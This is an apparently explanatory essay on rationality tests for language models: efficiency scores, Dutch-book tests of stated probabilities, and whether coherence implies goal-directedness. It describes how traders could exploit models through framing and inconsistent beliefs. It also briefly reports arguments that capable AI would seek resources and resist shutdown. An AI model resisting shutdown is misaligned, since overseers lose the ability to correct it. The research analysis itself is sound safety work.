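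These arguments concern what it is rational to prefer, and a developer who only wants to prevent losses has simpler options. A program could record the system's trades and reject any that would return it to an earlier position with less money. The system's preferences would still be inconsistent, and its efficiency score would still be low. Thornley argues in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* that no theorem shows an agent must pursue strategies worse than some available alternative just because it cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility. A low score therefore shows where a trader might look for a profit but does not guarantee one.

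### Two wordings with perfect scores

A system can also score 1 on every test and still contradict itself when a trader changes the wording. Suppose a model spends 70 percent of its budget on good A under one wording and 30 percent under another, whatever the prices. The first spending rule maximizes the utility function x_A^0.7·x_B^0.3, and the second maximizes x_A^0.3·x_B^0.7. A dataset collected under only one of the wordings therefore scores 1, however many budgets it contains.

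Now suppose the model has 100 points to spend under each frame. Under the first, at prices (2, 1), it spends 70 points on 35 units of A and 30 points on 30 units of B. Under the second, at prices (1, 2), it buys 30 units of A and 35 of B. Each bundle would have cost 95 points at the other frame's prices (35 + 60 for the first bundle and 60 + 35 for the second). The CCEI of the pooled choices is 0.95, and a trader can gain 5 points on each purchase. A larger difference between the frames makes the contradiction much worse.

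| Share spent on A, by frame | First frame, prices (2, 1) | Second frame, prices (1, 2) | Cost at the other's prices | Pooled CCEI | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | (35, 30) | (30, 35) | 95 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 90% and 10% | (45, 10) | (10, 45) | 65 | 0.65 | 35% |

A trader who can also choose the prices can gain more. If the model spends a share s on the more expensive good each time, and that good costs k times as much as the other, each bundle costs 100·(s/k + k(1 − s)) at the prices where the model chose the other bundle. This cost is lowest when k is the square root of s/(1 − s). If the model spends 70 percent on the more expensive good, the best price ratio for the trader is about 1.5, which yields a gain of 8.3 percent. If it spends 90 percent, the best ratio is 3 and the gain is 40 percent.

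To profit, the trader needs to match the frames to the prices. If the model saw the first frame when A was cheap and the second when B was cheap, it would buy (70, 15) and then (15, 70). Each bundle would cost 155 points at the other's prices, so the choices would not contradict each other and the trader would make no profit. A trader who encountered the two frames at random would gain less than one who wrote the descriptions. When a system shops online, sellers write many of the descriptions it reads.

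Actual models have this weakness to different degrees. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, preferred a safer portfolio when the options were described in sentences and a riskier one when they were shown in a table. Buchanan and Foster warn that people who delegate allocation decisions to a model also delegate authority to its preferences, which may be impossible for them to observe and may depend on irrelevant features of the menu.

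Even a score pooled across several wordings covers only the ones that the tester included, while a trader could keep searching for another.

### Bets against inconsistent beliefs

The budget experiments don't test for inconsistent beliefs, which are another source of losses. The risk task states that each asset pays out with a 50 percent chance, so the model doesn't have to estimate the probabilities. A system that has to estimate them itself can have inconsistent beliefs about events even if its preferences between goods are consistent.

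*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives a simple case. An agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to A and 0.5 to B, although exactly one of them must happen. If the agent will pay up to its stated probability for a ticket that pays 1 when the event occurs, a bookmaker can sell it both tickets for a total of 1.1 and pay out exactly 1. These bets form a Dutch book, because the agent loses 0.1 whichever event happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of stated probabilities fits some probability distribution if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it, which is a counterpart to Afriat's theorem for this setting.

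In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this result to test 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model a stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. The questions covered 14 events built from four basic ranges, such as a return above zero or one outside the two middle ranges. They asked about each event in a separate session, as if the questions came from different users, and repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

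A computer then looked for the most profitable set of bets. If pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against it), and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if the event happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise, the guaranteed profit is

max over b with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of { min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) }.

The inner minimum is the bookmaker's profit in the worst outcome, and the outer maximum is that profit under the best choice of stakes. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined, instead of their sum, 0.7833. The bookmaker buys a third of a ticket on each separate range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined one. The payouts always cancel out, and the difference in prices leaves a profit of 0.011.

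Average profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Andrews and Sarkar show that the profit also equals the distance from a system's answers to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, measured by the largest change to any single answer. On average, making Mistral's answers coherent would therefore require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B.

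In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B alone, Andrews and Sarkar found that adding an irrelevant note to each question raised the model's incoherence by up to about tenfold. The notes with the largest effects stated a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent, or said that the person asking felt optimistic. Even mentioning a phone battery at 70 percent had a significant effect. Such notes can cause incoherence by pulling every answer in the same direction. If a model moves its probabilities for both an event and its opposite toward 70 percent, they add up to more than 100 percent.

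The model also became slightly less coherent when the company was named and much less coherent when a news headline was added, though a forecaster might want both pieces of information. Questions about two stocks or several days raised incoherence too, because the answers then had to satisfy more logical relationships. But when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt, incoherence fell almost to zero. The model could evidently make its answers consistent when it saw the questions together, but a user who asks one question at a time does not get this benefit.

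Random variation explains little of the problem. Averaging five answers to each question helped only modestly, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95 percent of the questions. That stability would help a bookmaker, who could expect to get the same price again.

Andrews and Sarkar treat the models' stated probabilities as prices, but nobody placed bets against the models. They describe the profits as measures of incoherence, not financial returns. A model might refuse to bet at its stated probability, or demand a better price. If it bought tickets only at 0.05 below its stated probabilities and sold them only at 0.05 above, the guaranteed profit would fall by 0.05 per unit staked. That would eliminate GPT-OSS-120B's average loss but leave most of Mistral's. The study also gave the models no budget tasks, so it does not show whether a model with a higher CCEI is harder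 to bet against.

Other tests of beliefs give mixed evidence on whether reasoning helps. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that models assigned lower confidence to logically easier questions 31 percent of the time. Reasoning step by step made the confidence estimates more useful but not coherent. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violated Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, but improved drastically when they could reason and run code. In some of their tests the prompt supplied the necessary probabilities, so a program could calculate the answer exactly, whereas there is no such formula for a model's confidence in its own answer.

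### Repairing inconsistent answers

Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, treat both kinds of exploitation as a safety concern for models that act on people's behalf, for instance in automated negotiations. They propose a "rationality layer", a separate procedure that turns a model's raw answers into consistent ones without retraining the model.

For beliefs, the layer samples the model repeatedly and derives coherent probabilities from the results. If a program asks many times which of several outcomes will happen and counts the answers, the shares add up to 1. For preferences, the layer treats the model's answers to each pair of options like votes. It divides the options into two groups so that as many of the majority preferences as possible run between the groups, then divides each group in the same way until it has a full ranking. If the majorities form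 a circle, any ranking must overrule at least one of them.

A repair of this kind makes the answers consistent, but not necessarily right. For the agent that gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two events of which exactly one will happen, the closest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45. Forecasters often measure error by squaring the difference between a probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The repair lowers the total squared error from 0.41 to 0.405 if the first event happens, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if the second does. The improvement is small in both cases, and one of the two forecasts always gets worse.

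The layer also has to handle related questions together. If a trader asks for one price today and another next week, and the layer handles the two requests separately, each answer may be coherent on its own while the pair guarantees a loss. The same could happen with preferences if two wordings lead to different rankings, even if neither ranking contains a cycle.

### When beliefs and choices do not match

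A model can have coherent beliefs and consistent preferences and still fail to combine them. It might give an event a probability of 0.8 when asked for a forecast, but manage a portfolio as if the probability were 0.5. If it were risk-neutral and acted on both figures, a trader could sell it a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens for 0.75 in the first setting, then buy the ticket back for 0.55 in the second.

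Detecting this requires tests that compare the two. Andrews describes one for portfolios, based on a theorem by Echenique and Kota Saito. The test checks whether a single set of beliefs and a single attitude to risk could explain all the choices. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the comparison for medical diagnoses.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chances of completing tasks and decided whether to accept contracts for those tasks. All of them quite consistently accepted contracts when their estimated chance of success was above a threshold, and their decisions were approximately rational given those estimates.

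A model that decides rationally can still lose money if its estimates are wrong. Suppose a contract pays 1 for success and costs 1 for failure. A model that believes it will succeed 70 percent of the time expects to gain 0.4, so it accepts. If it actually succeeds 40 percent of the time, it loses 0.2 on average, and it will keep accepting such contracts until its estimate changes. Its beliefs are coherent and its decisions fit them, so neither a Dutch book test nor an efficiency score would reveal the error.

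### Deception and poor judgment

Rabinowicz describes the exploiter in these arguments as a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent. If such a bookie can still profit, the agent's own beliefs or preferences must be inconsistent. Someone who sells a used car with a hidden defect also profits, but the buyer may have been consistent and only uninformed.

Budget experiments cannot detect whether a model is easily deceived because the returns in the prompt are true by definition. Suppose a seller tells a model that one asset returns 0.8 dollars per point when it really returns 0.1, and truthfully says that another returns 0.2. A model that divides its points in proportion to the stated returns will put most of them on the first asset. It will still score 1 because its choices fit the stated returns perfectly. To measure this weakness, a tester would have to include false claims and see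 whether the model checked them.

A coherent system can also be badly wrong without anyone lying to it. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. No Dutch book is possible against this forecaster because the probabilities are consistent, but anyone with ordinary knowledge of the stock market could make money by betting against the forecast.

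Some consistent habits even give sellers a reason to raise their prices. The program that spends half its budget on each good always scores 1. If good A returns 0.8 units per point, the program spends 50 points on 40 units. If A's only seller raises the price tenfold, the program still spends 50 points but gets only 4 units. A program that divides its points in proportion to the returns also scores 1, but it would spend less on A after the same price increase. If good B returns 0.2 units per point, the program's spending on A would fall from 80 points to 29.

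## Whether a high score is evidence of goal-directedness

A goal-directed system selects its actions because they bring about some outcome, and it adapts them when circumstances change. A model that divides 100 points between two goods 25 times has nothing to adapt to except the prices. To get from its efficiency score to a conclusion about goals, we need a chain of claims:

1. The model's answers to a set of budget questions are consistent with one another.
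2. Some utility function fits those answers.
3. The same utility function fits what the model does in other tasks.
4. The model chooses its actions because they raise that utility.

A CCEI of 1 establishes the first claim, apart from exact ties, and the second then follows by Afriat's theorem. The third claim, about how far the model's preferences extend, and the fourth, about what causes its behavior, need separate evidence.

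### Transfer between tasks in people

Consistency can carry over from one task to another even if preferences do not. Someone might invest cautiously and bet recklessly, and be perfectly consistent within each task. Comparing efficiency scores across tasks therefore tests only whether consistency carries over. To test whether preferences carry over, a researcher has to score the choices from both tasks together, or use the preferences from one task to predict choices in the other.

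In the study of 1,055 shoppers, Chen and colleagues found an average CCEI of 0.941 for investment decisions in an experiment and 0.946 for supermarket groceries. The rank correlation between the two scores was −0.011, and the correlations for three other consistency indices were between −0.007 and 0.050. The researchers also tested whether each person's choices were more consistent than the same spending shares shuffled across rounds. About 77 percent of people passed in the experiment and 23 percent in the supermarket. Those who passed in the experiment were no more likely than the others to pass in the supermarket.

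Scores from different laboratory tasks were more closely related. Among 302 people, the correlation was 0.412 between the risk and sharing tasks, 0.305 between risk and food, and 0.254 between sharing and food. Habits that people carry from one task to another may explain part of this. About a quarter of the participants picked options near the middle whenever the two prices were similar. Of those who did so in the risk task, 45 percent also did so in the sharing task, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Chen and colleagues think such patterns are more likely to come from people using the same rule of thumb on similar screens than from a link between attitudes to risk and to sharing.

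Unreliable scores could also hide a real link between how people choose in the laboratory and how they choose in shops. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) had people divide money between themselves and their best friend, using a diagram, a slider or a list of options. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between people, where values below 0.5 count as poor. In their main experiment, with 148 people and 40 rounds per task, the CCEI's reliability was 0.43 to 0.52 when people repeated a task in the same format and 0.37 to 0.41 between formats. When 97 of the participants returned five months later, it was 0.51.

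Another experiment, *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, found a correlation of −0.033 between two CCEI measurements of the same people. The correlation for the Houtman-Maks index was higher, at 0.303, possibly because one bad choice affects that index less.

Nitsch and colleagues attribute the low reliability mainly to how little people's scores differ, since most scored high. Letting people revise some of their choices did not make the scores more reliable. Predicting that everyone would get the average score was about twice as accurate as predicting that each person would repeat an earlier score.

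We can estimate whether this explains the result for shoppers. Unreliable measurement shrinks a correlation roughly as follows:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other).

Suppose the laboratory score has a reliability of 0.5. The supermarket score's reliability is about 0.15, estimated from the average correlation between scores from different two-year periods. A true correlation of 0.4 would then appear as about 0.11. With 1,055 people, sampling error is about 0.06 in either direction, so the observed −0.011 is hard to reconcile with a true correlation that large. A true correlation below about 0.2 could have gone undetected.

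Chen and colleagues also tested whether shoppers' supermarket preferences stayed the same between seasons. They scored each shopper's purchases from two seasons separately, then together. If the combined score falls below the lower of the two separate scores, purchases from one season conflict with purchases from the other. Combining purchases makes conflicts more likely even if preferences stay the same, so they compared each drop with the drop they found after splitting the same purchases at random.

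The average drop was 0.012 between spring and winter, compared with 0.010 for random divisions. It was 0.035 between mealtimes and other times of day, compared with 0.030 for random divisions. Both differences are statistically significant but small, so one utility function fits a shopper's purchases across these periods almost as well as it would if the periods made no difference.

### Transfer between tasks in language models

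GPT-3.5-Turbo's fitted preferences were nearly identical in all four domains, but this is weak evidence of transfer. A preference about risk does not imply any particular preference about meat, and applying a single arithmetic rule in every domain would produce the same match.

A better test would keep the outcomes the same and change the task. A model that divides its points in proportion to the returns acts as if its utility were the square root of the money it receives. With returns of 0.8 and 0.2, it ends up with an even chance of $64 or $4. The average of the two square roots is (8 + 2)/2 = 5, which is also the square root of 25. If the model has this utility function, it should give up the gamble for a certain $30 but not for a certain $20, a choice that a program able only to divide points could not make.

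Four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did badly on a similar comparison, often choosing the safer of two gambles but pricing the riskier one higher.

The evidence is better within a single format. In the pairwise choices in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, for example, some choices predicted the rest well. Language models' preferences therefore seem to extend well to new questions of the same kind, but much less reliably to new kinds of question.

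### Why coherence might lead to goals

Some writers on AI safety argue that capable systems will end up maximizing utility, whatever their designers intended. Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* traces the argument to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro and sets it out roughly as follows. An agent that cannot be described as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse, by its own standards, than an available alternative. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not do that, so it will be possible to describe them as maximizing expected utility. People who make this argument often add that such systems will probably pursue goals, seek resources and resist being shut down.

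*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on Arbital, asks why an AI would care about a formalism that is popular among academics. The usual answer is that an agent that departs from the formalism is open to money pumps. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* illustrates this with circular preferences between fruits.

If this argument is right, we should expect highly capable systems to score well on budget tasks. This does not imply that every system with a high score is highly capable or pursues any goal.

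Shah made a more basic objection in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). Any behavior maximizes some utility function if the function can depend on the whole history of what happens. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to the history in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. The robot has no goal in any ordinary sense, so being describable as a utility maximizer is no evidence of goals.

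GARP avoids this triviality because it requires a utility function that depends only on the quantities in a bundle, stays the same from round to round and rises with quantity. No such function fits the choices of the earlier chooser, who bought (0.4, 0.8) in one round and (1, 0) in the next and had a CCEI of 0.8, so that chooser fails GARP. A utility function over histories fits the same choices easily, since it can give 1 to that exact pair of purchases and 0 to any other pair.

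johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, uses a comparable restriction for systems that act over several steps. The system has values only over the state of the world at a final time, so the path it takes to get there does not count. Suppose a robot can end the day with a door either open or shut. It leaves the door open on days when it starts in the kitchen and shuts it on days when it starts in the hall. If only the final state of the door matters, we can reject the claim that the robot prefers the door open, and also the claim that it prefers it shut. (It could still be indifferent, a possibility that GARP limits by assuming that more is better.)

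Systems can fail GARP, so passing it is informative, but a system can pass by following a simple rule, such as spending half the budget on each good. Suppose that before each round, the chooser can press a button that doubles its budget for free. A chooser maximizing any utility function that rises with quantity would press it. A program that only splits its budget would never press it, yet its splits would still score 1. The budget task has no such button, so it cannot distinguish a system that tries to get more from one that only divides what it is given.

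### Pressure toward coherence

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez thinks Shah's argument is sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) describes one such connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, which is that coherence arguments may discourage behavior even if they permit it.

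Suppose a trading program already has the goal of making money, but its preferences between three stocks are circular, so it keeps paying fees for nothing. A utility function over histories could describe this behavior as optimal. But if the program can detect the fees and change its own rules, it has a reason to remove the circular preferences, because it would then make more money. A developer who selects programs by their profits would also tend to eliminate such preferences.

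This pressure acts only on systems that lose something when their choices conflict. A program that splits its budget evenly is consistent from the start, so its perfect score is not evidence that such pressure shaped it. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost nothing when its answers conflicted in the budget experiment, because the points were imaginary. If selection made its answers consistent, it did so during training on other tasks.

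### Avoiding losses without maximizing utility

Thornley disputes the premise that only utility maximizers can avoid self-defeating choices. Thornley goes through the theorems that people cite for it and finds that none of them states it:

- The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem says which axioms an agent's preferences must satisfy if it is to count as maximizing expected utility. It does not mention losses.
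- Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs.
- The complete class theorem links avoiding bad policies to maximizing expected utility, but it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley's counterexample is someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album who prefers neither. If this person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If the dollar makes no difference, their preferences are incomplete, and no utility function can represent them.

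A trader might try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg plus a dollar, swaps them for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up a dollar poorer. Thornley proposes that the agent follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, the agent refuses the second swap and keeps the album. Thornley shows that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backward from them.

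The same reasoning applies to budgets, where a system can pursue a goal and still get a low efficiency score. Suppose a chooser wants as much as possible of two goods but has no view on how to trade one off against the other, so it always spends its whole budget but splits it arbitrarily. It could easily make the two purchases that give a CCEI of 0.8, and over 25 rounds it could score no better than a random chooser. Yet it would still press the button that doubles its budget and, if it followed Thornley's policy, would refuse to complete a loop of trades that returned it to an earlier position with less money.

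Defenders of the coherence arguments reply that an agent with no preference between two options should not object to swapping them, so a trader can use that lack of preference to complete a cycle of trades. Thornley's policy blocks this, but it requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. The proof that the policy never conflicts with the agent's preferences also assumes that the agent has foresight. An agent therefore needs either complete preferences or extra abilities such as these, and the defenders consider complete preferences the simpler solution.

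They also argue that an agent with a single gap is almost a utility maximizer. That is true, but an agent could have many gaps and behave very differently. Some defenders claim only that the most powerful agents will probably come close to maximizing expected utility, even if no theorem requires it. This is a prediction about what developers will build and what training will produce, so evidence about real systems can count for or against it.

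In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) also concludes that this argument fails, but finds that working out where it goes wrong gives some insight into how to model advanced AI systems.

Even a successful coherence argument would not establish what a system wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. It also argues that a rational agent need not follow the theory, and that it may be impossible to place values on one scale, as seems to be the case with the egg and the album.

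### Measuring goal-directedness directly

Other researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness itself. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can credit a system with goals to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behavior. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares a prediction that assumes the system is pursuing a given utility function with some degree of skill to one that assumes it picks every action with equal probability.

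For a single decision with n possible actions, the measure is

MEG = max over β of the average of [log p_β(action | situation) − log(1/n)],

where p_β(action | situation) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action). A β of 0 means that the utility function has no influence on the choice, and a larger β means that the system more reliably picks the best action. This formula is the least committal way to predict a system that achieves a given average utility, since it assumes nothing else about how the system behaves.

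In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting β is log 2, which gives that frequency. The average log probability of the mouse's actions is −0.50 with this β and −0.69 under random choice, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

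We can add a mouse that always goes left and use the formula to compare a test in which the cheese is always on the left with one in which it is equally likely to be on either side.

| Mouse | MEG, cheese always on the left | MEG, cheese on either side |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always goes left | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |

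The mouse that always goes left looks perfectly goal-directed as long as the cheese is on the left. A measure of goal-directedness is therefore only as good as the range of situations in which a researcher applies it. The last row reflects a deliberate choice by MacDermott and colleagues to count reliably avoiding an outcome as just as goal-directed as reliably achieving it.

A trivial program can get the highest possible MEG on a budget task. If the program can put any whole number of points from 0 to 100 on the first good, it has 101 options. When utility is the product of the two quantities, only an even split maximizes it, so a program that always splits evenly gets the maximum MEG of log 101, or about 4.6. Like the efficiency score, this shows only that the utility function predicts the choices.

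But MEG also depends on what the choices can affect. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has no goal-directedness toward a utility that its decisions cannot influence. In the GPT experiment, nobody paid out any money, so the model's MEG for real dollars was zero, however consistent its answers were. Its MEG for the imaginary dollars in the prompt could still be high. A researcher looking for evidence of a goal beyond the text would have to give the model choices with real effects.

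Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways in which a system's behavior could have arisen. Their measure is

G = P(behavior | chosen to do well on a random reward) / P(behavior | chosen at random).

A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which only a few states or moves provide, because a system has to plan ahead to reach them. The researchers cannot calculate these probabilities directly for a complex system, so they train a classifier to tell the two kinds of behavior apart. If both are equally common in the training data and the classifier gives an 80 percent probability that a behavior came from pursuing a reward, G is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

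Xu and Rivera first tested this in 10,000 small simulated worlds, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether the system stayed in the same state. Reward-seeking systems did so less often and tended to move through states from which they could reach more states.

They then fine-tuned versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on math problems. Some versions received feedback on every token, and others on only one randomly chosen token per text. A classifier using the models' internal activations could usually tell these versions apart, even on a different set of math problems. This result is weak evidence about goals, because feedback on fewer tokens does not necessarily make a language model plan further ahead.

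Multi-step tasks come closer to what people usually mean by pursuing a goal. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks that required them to gather information, think hard and carry out a plan. They used subtasks to estimate what each model could do, then checked whether it used those abilities in the full task. For example, if a model's subtask results imply that it could succeed at the full task 80 percent of the time, but it succeeds only 50 percent, it is not making full use of its abilities.

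Most of the models fell short in this way. Their goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from their raw performance. Prompts meant to motivate them had only a moderate effect. The researchers assigned the goals, so these results show how well the models pursue a given goal, not whether they have goals of their own. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may make better use of their abilities.

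### How much a high score should change our minds

A high score is evidence of goal-directedness only to the extent that goal-directed systems are more likely to get one. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(high score | goal-directed) / P(high score | not goal-directed).

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that we initially give a model a 20 percent chance of being goal-directed, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that 90 percent of goal-directed systems get a high score.

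The strength of the evidence depends on how the other systems choose. If they all chose at random, about 0.1 percent of them would get a high score, the likelihood ratio would be 900, and the probability of goal-directedness would rise to 99.6 percent. Suppose instead that 60 percent of them follow a fixed rule, 30 percent switch between rules and 10 percent choose randomly. If 95 percent of the fixed-rule systems, 20 percent of the switching systems and practically none of the random ones get a high score, then 63 percent of the other systems do (0.57 + 0.06 = 0.63), and the likelihood ratio is only 1.4.

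| Illustrative evidence | If goal-directed | If not | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, random choice the only alternative | 0.90 | 0.001 | 900 | 99.6% |
| High score, mixed alternatives | 0.90 | 0.63 | 1.4 | 26% |
| High score after training for consistency | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 20% |
| Low score, mixed alternatives | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 6% |
| Presses the button that doubles its budget | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 67% |

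Repeating the budget test would not help much. A fixed rule that passes once will almost always pass again, so the odds should not be multiplied by 1.4 for each of 100 runs. Even if the repetitions exposed every system that switches between rules, the ratio would rise only from 1.4 to 0.90/0.57, or about 1.6.

With these numbers, a low score changes the probability more than a high one does. This assumes that nearly all goal-directed systems score high, which may be wrong. A goal-directed system might score low because it has gaps in its preferences or loses track of the rounds. If only 60 percent of goal-directed systems scored high, the likelihood ratio for a high score would be 0.60/0.63, slightly below 1, and the result would be almost no evidence for or against goal-directedness.

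The button test is more informative than the budget score because a system that only splits budgets has little reason to press the button. A model might still press it because its training text contains many examples of people accepting free money, so a tester should vary what the button does and how the model can reach it. If the two tests were independent, adding a high budget score to a successful button test would raise the probability of goal-directedness only from 67 to 74 percent.
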